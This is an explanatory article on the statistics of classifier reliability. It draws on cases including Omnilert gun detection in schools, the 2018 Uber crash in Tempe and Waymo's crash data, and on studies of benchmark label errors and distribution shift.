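The students also allege that more than 99% of Omnilert's alerts in the county were false. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) compares this allegation with the inspector general's findings. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. So for every 10,000 objects the software flagged, the schools received about 400 alerts, and fewer than four of those required a call to the police.

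As Matthews points out, some alerts concerned replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so the figure does not mean that the software was wrong 99% of the time. It also does not mean that the software wrongly flags 99% of harmless objects, because even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare enough.

Suppose a detector examines 1,000,000 objects, one of which is a gun. It catches 99% of guns and wrongly flags 0.1% of other objects. The expected number of correct alerts is 0.99, and the expected number of false alarms is 999,999 × 0.001, or about 1,000. The general formula is

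share of alerts that are correct = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the base rate, h is the hit rate and f is the false alarm rate. Here it gives about 0.001, so only one alert in roughly 1,000 concerns a real gun, although the detector is 99.9% accurate.

The table shows what different improvements would achieve at the same base rate of one in a million.

| Hit rate | False alarm rate | False alarms per million objects | Chance that an alert is correct |
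|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,011 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 102 |
| 90% | 0.001% | 10 | 1 in 12 |

Catching every gun would barely change the result, because nearly all the alerts come from the 999,999 other objects. The base rate matters just as much as the false alarm rate. If one object in 100 were a gun, about 91% of the original detector's alerts would be correct. On a test set that is half guns, the figure would be 99.9%. Developers who see only that test result could easily assume that an alert means there is a gun.

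A stated probability can mislead in the same way. The students allege that the software gave a 90% probability that Allen had a gun. If that score were calibrated, about nine in ten objects with the same score would be guns. But fewer than 1% of forwarded alerts required the police, so either very few alerts had such high scores, the scores were far too high, or many of the alerts were for replicas.

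A gun detector whose alerts each have a one in 1,000 chance of being correct can still be useful, depending on how people respond to them. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each image, checking 1,000 alerts takes a little over eight hours, which many people would accept to find one gun. Sending armed officers to all 1,000 would be dangerous and intolerable.

Human reviewers can also miss errors. If they dismissed 96% of the false alarms in the example, 40 would remain, and these would tend to be the most convincing. A second reviewer looking at the same blurred picture may make the same mistake as the first. At Kenwood, Omnilert's staff passed the image on, and the school system's reviewers caught the error.

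### A gun that set off no alert

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old with a pistol killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, and then killed himself. The school also had Omnilert, but a district spokesman confirmed that the system had failed to detect the pistol, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025).

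The district said the software failed because the gunman was too far from the cameras, while the company said the gun was not visible, according to *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, a CNN report by Musa from the following week. Omnilert later told WPLN News that the district had installed the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras. One camera with the software was in the cafeteria, but it was pointing at a different part of the room.

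If the pistol was in the picture but too small to recognise, the classifier missed it, and a test set with enough distant guns could have revealed the weakness. If the pistol was never in the picture, no image test would have counted it as a miss, although the result for the students was the same. If a gun were equally likely to appear in front of any camera, software running on a quarter of the cameras would catch only about 25% of guns, even with a hit rate of 99%.

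Antonyous Henin, a student the gunman wounded, is suing Omnilert. According to Matthews, the suit alleges that the company did not adequately disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

A gun can also come into view too late for an alert to help. Omnilert's chief executive told CNN that the system usually starts an emergency response within 20 seconds of detecting a weapon. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union replied that most attackers keep their guns hidden until shortly before they use them. He said such systems have no chance of preventing a school shooting. The evidence can't establish that, but he and Marc Zimmerman, who studies firearm injuries at the University of Michigan, told CNN that no data showed that gun detectors prevent shootings.

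There is better evidence that the software can recognise a real gun. Omnilert says several cameras at Antioch, including the one in the cafeteria, detected police officers' weapons after the shooting. According to Gizmodo, the district's spokesman also said the system detected officers' guns that day and had detected other guns in the past. Both the seller and the buyer have an interest in saying this, but their claims are specific and nobody seems to dispute them.

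One school district ran its own test of the software, with armed officers as the subjects. EUSD's *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022* describes a car park camera that gave no detections. The district's staff thought this understandable for an officer with a rifle in the distance, but another officer had held up a weapon well within the advertised range. Such trials show that the software can detect guns and that it can fail in good conditions, but they are far too small to give a hit rate.

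### Changing labels before the Tempe crash

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit and killed her at 39 mph. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, when the car was nearly 110 metres away.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed those seconds from the car's records. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how the system used its labels to predict where objects would go. It could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It generally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane, then combined this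 goal with the object's previous positions to predict its path.

Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it could not work out from past movement which way the object was heading. An object labelled "other" also had no goal, and the system treated it as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
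| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

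Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but each time the system changed her label, it went back to predicting that she would stay still. When a label lasted long enough for the system to predict movement, it predicted that she would move along the road. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every prediction kept her out of the car's path. The system then planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later she was too far into the lane for that to work.

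The system never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have been enough, because the system did not assume that pedestrians away from a crosswalk wanted to cross. It could predict a crossing from their movement only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

The delay used up the distance the car needed to stop. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could increase at 5 m/s³. From 45 mph, a stop within those limits takes about 42 metres, 26 while the braking builds up and 16 at full strength. The car was about 48 metres from Herzberg when the system first labelled her a bicycle, and little more than 20 metres away when the system predicted a collision.

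An accuracy score on single images cannot measure this error. Two systems could each mislabel a pedestrian in ten successive images, one as "bicycle" every time and the other alternating between "bicycle" and "other". Both would have an accuracy of zero, but under Uber's design only the first could build up a record of the pedestrian's movement. A system that labeled half the images correctly but kept changing its label could do worse than one that gave the same wrong label every time.

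Repeated observations can make a classifier safer, though less so when its errors are correlated. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of images, and its misses are independent, it will miss the same pedestrian in five consecutive images once in 100,000 times. In practice the misses are not independent, since a dark coat at night is just as dark in the next image. Braking when any one of the five images produces a detection also allows up to five times as many false alarms. Even so, a mediocre classifier can be useful if the system combines its answers sensibly, which Uber's system failed to do when it kept discarding more than five seconds of observations.

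### The backups

The same labels would not necessarily have led to a death, because Uber relied on a human operator to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber had used two people in each test car until less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019). The operator that night was looking down towards a mobile phone from six seconds before impact until one second before. The NTSB gave this as the probable cause of the crash, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

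Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. A more accurate classifier can therefore make its human backup less attentive, because someone who needs to correct it once a year has much less reason to keep watching than someone who needs to correct it once an hour.

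Uber had also built a delay into the system's emergency response. When the system predicted a collision that would need hard braking, it waited one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over, without warning the operator. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If the collision was still avoidable after the delay, the car would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though braking hard would have made the impact less severe. In Tempe, the delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact.

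The car, a Volvo, had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies feared that the two sets of radar would interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse. Even so, a second system that did not rely on Uber's labels would have had a good chance of saving her.

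After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can no longer avoid a collision. It also arranged for Volvo's systems to stay on. According to Fortune, the company told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is Uber's own estimate, and it does not show how much of the improvement came from better labels and how much from using them better.

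## How rare a failure can a test set detect?

A test set can measure only failures common enough to appear in it. A perfect score on 10,000 images is still compatible with a true error rate of about one in 3,300, and a car or a medical scanner may need to fail far less often than that.

Any error rate measured on a test set is an estimate, because another 10,000 images would have given a slightly different number. The typical size of this chance variation is the standard error. If the true error rate is p and the n images are independent, it is

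√(p × (1 − p) / n).

For LeNet-5's 0.8% error rate on MNIST, the standard error is √(0.008 × 0.992 / 10,000), or about 0.09 percentage points. The measured rate falls within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so LeNet-5's true error rate could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.0%.

The best MNIST classifiers now make around 13 mistakes. Suppose another classifier makes 18, and eight of the mistakes are the same. Then the first classifier alone got five images wrong, and the second alone got ten wrong. If the two were equally good, each of those 15 images would be like a coin toss, and 15 tosses split at least as unevenly as ten to five about 30% of the time. The difference between 99.87% and 99.82% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

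### What a perfect score rules out

A classifier that fails once in a million images will get through 10,000 of them without a mistake 99% of the time. Putting p = 0 into the formula would then give a standard error of zero, even though the classifier does sometimes fail. It is more useful to work out how high a classifier's error rate could be while still leaving a reasonable chance of a perfect score.

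The probability of labelling one image correctly is 1 − p, so the probability of labelling n independent images correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3 / n.

If a classifier makes no mistakes on n test images, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 images the bound is 0.03%, and any classifier with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million images without a mistake, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion.

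A few mistakes raise the requirement quickly:

| Mistakes in the test | Upper bound with 10,000 images | Images needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 0.05% | 4.7 million |
| 3 | 0.08% | 7.8 million |
| 13 | 0.21% | 20.7 million |

For misses, n is only the number of images that contain the dangerous thing. In the earlier braking example that was only 200 of the 10,000, so a classifier that found every pedestrian in the test might still miss up to 1.5% of them in use. If five of the 200 were pushing a bicycle, as Elaine Herzberg was, finding all five would rule out only miss rates above 45%. (With so few images the approximation fails, so this figure comes from the exact equation.)

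### Thousands of pictures of the same thing

These formulas assume that mistakes are independent, but in video they rarely are. A camera that takes 30 images a second collects 3 million in about 28 hours, but many of them show the same person in the same coat under the same street light.

A standard correction divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of images of each person and r is the correlation between mistakes on the same person. A test set might contain 3 million images of 10,000 pedestrians, 300 of each. If r is 0, they count as 3 million independent images. If r is 0.1, they count as about 97,000, and a perfect score shows only that the error rate is below roughly one in 32,000. If r is 1, they count as 10,000.

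A developer cannot measure r if the classifier made no mistakes, because there are none to compare. The cautious choice is then to count pedestrians instead of images.

MNIST has the same weakness on a small scale, since 4,999 of its test digits came from 48 Census employees. If some people's handwriting is consistently hard for a classifier to read, the effective sample size is closer to 48 than to 4,999. Even if the classifier read all 4,999 digits correctly, up to about 6% of similar writers could still have such handwriting.

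### Mistakes in the answer key

People also make mistakes when they label test images. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten popular datasets for wrong labels. Checking every image by hand would have cost too much, so they used a classifier to find suspicious ones. They compared its probabilities with the given labels to estimate how many labels were wrong, then selected that number of images, starting with those where the classifier most strongly preferred another class. They asked five paid online workers which label fitted each selected image, and counted the original label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

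| Test set | Images | Selected as suspicious | Confirmed as wrong | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the images that the classifier did not select. For 1,428 of the ImageNet images, most workers preferred the classifier's suggested label to the original. For another 597, most saw the objects named by both labels, so no single label could have been right.

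On MNIST, the workers agreed on a better label for ten of the 15 digits. A program that read every digit perfectly would therefore be marked wrong at least ten times, and the best classifiers make about 13 mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that the workers could be wrong about a few of these labels. Even so, MNIST can hardly show that a new classifier reads digits better, and one with fewer than ten mistakes would probably be reproducing the labellers' errors.

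Large networks seem especially good at reproducing wrong labels. On the ImageNet images with correctable labels, Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks matched the original labels more often than smaller ones, but matched the corrected labels less often. There were too few such images to change the ranking on the full test set, but ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled images had been 6% higher.

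Wrong labels are a much bigger obstacle to measuring rare failures. At MNIST's rate, a test set of 3 million images would contain 4,500 wrong labels, yet to show an error rate below one in a million, the classifier could not make a single real mistake on the whole set. Someone would have to inspect every image on which the classifier and the label disagreed to tell real mistakes from wrong labels. That is feasible, but it would miss images on which both made the same mistake. If the labeller and the classifier both overlooked a pedestrian in a dark coat, for example, the classifier's answer would be counted as correct.

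### Right once or right every time

Most benchmarks also give a model one try at each question, which can hide how often it would fail if people relied on it repeatedly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 AI models from leading companies on 544 easy questions about text and pictures. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions.

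The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given several tries, they answered every question correctly at least once. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related versions of the questions, they averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%).

Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time, and 100 in a row only about 5% of the time.

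The failure rates would be lower on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. The pattern of failures is still informative for anyone who uses AI to interpret images, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

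An ordinary image classifier usually gives the same answer for the same image, so repeating an image reveals little. The equivalent test is to use slightly different images of the same scene. A car's camera constantly captures such images, and in Tempe the differences were enough to make Uber's system keep changing its label.

### Are people more reliable than classifiers?

Driving requires much higher reliability than any of these tests can measure. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles driven, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal failure in 10 billion decisions, or a reliability of 99.99999999%.

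The best MNIST classifiers are about 99.87% accurate, so on these figures they fail 13 million times as often as drivers do. Their task is also easier, since every MNIST image is a centred digit, while a driver has to deal with whatever is on the road. A classifier would have to label 30 billion independent images without a mistake to show that it fails as rarely as drivers do.

The figure of 100 decisions per mile is a guess, but using 10 or 1,000 instead changes the result only by a factor of ten. In 2022 this comparison seemed to explain why driverless cars were progressing much more slowly than programs that generate text and pictures. Developers and benchmarks focused on average performance, and each further "nine" of reliability tends to take another round of engineering.

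But the MNIST figure counts every wrong label, while the driving figure counts only mistakes that killed someone. Drivers correct most of their bad decisions, for example by steering back after drifting out of a lane. Even crashes are rarely fatal. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* gives US rates for 2013 of 190 reported crashes and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 174 reported crashes for each death.

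The low death rate is also only partly due to drivers. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and Kalra and Paddock attribute much of the later fall to better vehicles, which can reduce deaths without drivers becoming more reliable.

Labelling things correctly is a different skill from avoiding disaster. With less than a second to look at each picture, people might well make more labelling mistakes than a neural network. But a driver who can't tell whether the shape ahead is a bag or a dog can still slow down.

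A classifier can be cautious too, by abstaining. If it handed the most confusing 0.2% of MNIST digits to a person, it might make extremely few mistakes on the rest, but MNIST couldn't confirm this. Even if the classifier rejected 20 digits and read the other 9,980 correctly, the upper bound on its error rate would still be 0.03%. Abstaining also requires someone with time to take over. A bank clerk has time to look at a doubtful check, but a person in a car travelling at 40 mph may not.

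So the gap of 13 million is not a sensible estimate of how much better classifiers must become. The testing problem remains, because fatal failures on the road must be very rare whatever causes them. The human average may also be too low a standard. Kalra and Paddock report that 41% of fatal crashes involve alcohol, so a car that only matched the average would probably be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver.

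### Counting miles instead of images

A more direct way to measure safety is to let the cars drive and count the crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles this would take, starting with the equation behind the rule of three and using miles in place of images. Human drivers have a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

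The table shows the miles needed for this and for two harder tests.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

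Estimating a rate to within 20% requires about 96 events, because (1.96 / 0.2)² is 96. At the human fatality rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone and would also need methods such as simulation.

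The distance needed to show an improvement depends heavily on its size. If driverless cars were only 5% less deadly, it would take 215 billion miles to show it. A very large improvement would take far fewer miles to show, and recent evidence about injuries suggests that the improvement is that large.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes on non-freeway roads with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

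| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Although three serious crashes is a small count, the difference from the 58 expected is too large to be luck. The 95% upper bound for three observed events is about 7.8, which is still 87% below 58.

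Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone, and it does not report them separately. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, so even a record of zero would barely have shown that Waymo was no worse. Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only if there are no deaths.

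Empty cars might make Waymo's injury figures look better than they should. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger, whereas a car with a human driver always has someone in it who could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that deployed airbags fell by about as much as injury crashes. Its cars were also in 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, who can be hurt whether or not the car is empty. Empty cars therefore probably explain only a small part of the difference.

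The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, though it relied on Waymo's mileage data. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers and an injury crash rate 81% below. The researchers counted 64 crashes that they judged an ordinary person would have reported to the police. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate the same rate for Waymo's competitors.

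The pessimism of 2022 now looks mistaken about injuries, at least on the streets where Waymo operates. But the crash record reflects the whole system, because the cars combine several sensors and remote staff can help them in confusing situations. It therefore doesn't show that Waymo's image classifiers have ten nines of accuracy. The record also covers many versions of the software and hardware. A new version could introduce a new fault, and it has no mileage of its own when Waymo has to decide whether to release it.

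## Does a good benchmark score carry over to real use?

A benchmark score helps someone choose a classifier only if it predicts how well the classifier will do the job they need it for. Researchers have often not checked this. *Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012) surveyed 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. Of these, 148 included experiments, and 55 used datasets from the UCI archive, a collection of standard datasets at the University of California, Irvine. Only one of the 148 interpreted its results in terms of the subject its data came from.

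Wagstaff writes that many researchers have tried to build the best classifier for the archive's iris and mushroom datasets, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. An accuracy of 80% might be enough for sorting irises, but someone about to eat a mushroom might want 99% or more. Because an accuracy that is adequate for one task can be too low for another, averaging accuracy over several datasets, as many papers do, is a poor measure of usefulness.

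Even 99% accuracy could be far too low for someone deciding which mushrooms to eat. If 5% of the mushrooms are poisonous, a classifier could call a fifth of those edible and still be 99% accurate.

The German loan dataset that Elkan criticised for its inconsistent costs shows how little attention researchers paid to what their data meant. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports that the archive's documentation also mixed up or misdescribed the codes for eight of the dataset's variables. It listed people who rented their homes as owners, and owners as people who lived rent-free. The dataset dates from 1994, but a corrected version appeared only in 2019. The mistake did not affect accuracy, because classifiers use only the codes. Anyone trying to explain a classifier's decisions to a bank would have been more likely to notice it.

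Wagstaff wanted researchers to report results such as money saved or operations avoided. One of the good examples in Wagstaff's paper is a system that detects oxygen deprivation in babies during birth. It could have caught half the cases early enough for doctors to intervene, with a false alarm rate of 7.5%. If fewer than about 13% of the babies were affected, a program that never raised an alarm would have been more accurate than this system.

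### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

A score might not even hold for new images of the same kind. Researchers test on the same images for years and keep the changes that raise the score, so their models could become fitted to those images. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

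For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two of the researchers labelled them using the original instructions. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Paid online workers looked at grids of 48 photographs and selected the ones that showed a given class. The researchers then chose 10,000 images and tested existing models on them. These are some of the results:

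| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
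| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

On the new test sets, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet, but the models' rankings hardly changed. The drops are too large to be due to chance. Better models tended to lose less: each extra point of accuracy on the original test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Overfitting to the old test images therefore seems an unlikely cause, since it should have made the newest models lose the most. Recht and colleagues could not exclude a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount, but they thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder.

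A further experiment supports this. It used three versions of the new ImageNet test set, all drawn from the same pool of photographs, with wrong labels removed by hand. The versions differed in how many workers had selected each image as an example of its class.

| Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
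| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

Choosing different correctly labelled photographs therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet and similar models.

In medicine, how researchers divide their images can matter just as much. *More slices, less truth* reports that studies of medical images usually find accuracies above 95% when they pick test images at random, but only 60% to 90% when they test on patients who were not in the training set. Random division can put neighbouring slices of one patient's scan in both the training and test sets. The problem persists. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* describes a classifier for rare neurological diseases that made no test errors. Its developers warn against relying on that result, partly because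 they had no patient identifiers and could not tell whether the same people were in both sets.

### The case for simple benchmarks

The stable rankings support using simple benchmarks to compare methods. A researcher can test whether a new training method helps by changing only the method and keeping the images fixed, and anyone can repeat the test cheaply. Longjohn and colleagues add that a standard benchmark can be a sensible first step before trials in expensive or high-stakes settings. If the method that does better on the benchmark usually does better elsewhere too, researchers can learn a lot without collecting new data for every experiment.

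Later studies found that this often holds for much larger changes in the images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models and found that standard accuracy predicted accuracy well on four other sets of natural images. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on data like the training data with their accuracy on shifted data. They rescaled both scores and measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line relationship with the other explains.

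| Familiar data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from known cameras | Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.881 |

The wildlife figure is for models that had first trained on ImageNet. For models trained only on the wildlife photographs, R² was 0.536.

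Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model of how such a pattern could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s, and the probability of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

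Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

A higher skill gives a higher accuracy whatever μ and σ are, so every test set ranks the classifiers in the same order. But the accuracies themselves can change a lot. Take two classifiers with skills of 2 and 1.5, and let all the images in each test set be equally difficult, so that σ is 0. If the difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5, the accuracies change as follows:

| Skill | Accuracy at difficulty 0 | Accuracy at difficulty 0.5 |
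|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 93.3% |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 84.1% |

The better classifier stays ahead and even widens its lead, as the better models did on the rebuilt CIFAR-10, but its error rate almost triples, from 2.3% to 6.7%. The error rate of the real winner on CIFAR-10 rose by a similar factor, from 1.6% to 4.5%. The original scores were good enough for choosing the best available model, but someone who needed fewer than 2% errors would have wrongly thought that model was suitable.

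In principle, the straight line could be used to predict the lower accuracy, but drawing it requires labelled images from the new setting. Training choices also did little to close the gap. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that its standard score predicts. Only training on larger and more diverse datasets improved effective robustness on several kinds of natural shift, and it did not do so reliably. One model trained on a larger version of ImageNet beat its predicted accuracy by 2.1 points, while another trained on 300 million images fell 0.23 points short.

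A stable accuracy ranking also doesn't show which mistakes the models make. Even if accuracy on one test set perfectly predicted accuracy on another, it could not distinguish the two equally accurate pedestrian classifiers described earlier.

Sometimes even the ranking of models on a benchmark doesn't predict their ranking in real use. Miller and colleagues trained models to find breast cancer in tissue images from several hospitals, then tested them on images from a new hospital, where the staining and imaging were different. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on the new ones. A single number doesn't seem to describe a classifier's skill here, perhaps because some models rely more than others on features that change with the hospital.

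*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes a way to spot such cases without labelling new images. The method measures how often pairs of models give the same answer on familiar images and on new ones. If the two rates lie on a straight line across many pairs, the models' accuracies on the two sets of images should too. But according to *ODP-Bench* (2025), current methods for predicting accuracy on shifted data fail when classes are strongly linked to misleading cues, which is also when a buyer would most need a warning.

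### Do better ImageNet models do better at other tasks?

Developers often take a network trained on ImageNet and retrain it on their own images. Earlier research found that choosing the network with the highest ImageNet score worked well for datasets of pictures from the web. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tried 19 networks on six datasets collected for practical purposes. The table gives the gain in each task's score, on a scale from 0 to 100, for each extra point of ImageNet accuracy among networks already above 70%.

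| Task | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in human cells | 0.29 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.05 |
| Identifying diseases of cassava leaves | 0.02 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.01 |
| Classifying land use in satellite images | 0.00 |

A network that scores ten points higher on ImageNet would therefore score about three points higher on the protein task but only a tenth of a point higher on the eye disease task.

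When a better ImageNet model brings little gain on a task, the task may have no room for improvement. Fang and colleagues point out that a mediocre ImageNet model can already reach 99% on MNIST, so a better one can add almost nothing. They therefore took four of their datasets from public competitions, where the winning entries show what scores are possible. On eye disease, the winner scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with doctors for which 1 is perfect. Using larger images, more training data and more varied image distortions, Fang and colleagues reached 0.896 with ResNet-50 and 0.890 with ResNet-152, a deeper version of the same network. There was still room for improvement, but the better ImageNet network did not raise the score. It is harder to rule out a lack of room for improvement on the satellite images, because they did not come from a competition.

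More recent networks show a similar pattern. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 models on nine ecological tasks, such as identifying plants, fungi and individual beluga whales. ImageNet accuracy explained only 34% of the variation in their average scores. For example, the best DINOv2 and AIMv2 models both scored 86.7% on ImageNet, but 41.7 and 36.9 on the ecological tasks.

Stevens estimates that when two models both score above 75% on ImageNet, the one with the higher ImageNet score does worse on BioBench about 30% of the time. That may be too low, because the estimate applies a formula for one kind of rank correlation to another. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the figure would be about 36%. At 50%, ImageNet scores would be no help in predicting which model does better on BioBench. ImageNet still has some value as a guide, since SigLIP 2 came first on both benchmarks among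 the best models from each family.

BioBench tests only ecology. It also trains a simple classifier on top of each network without adjusting the network itself, which could understate how well the network can perform. Fang and colleagues did adjust the networks and still found small gains, so the lack of adjustment probably doesn't explain the result.

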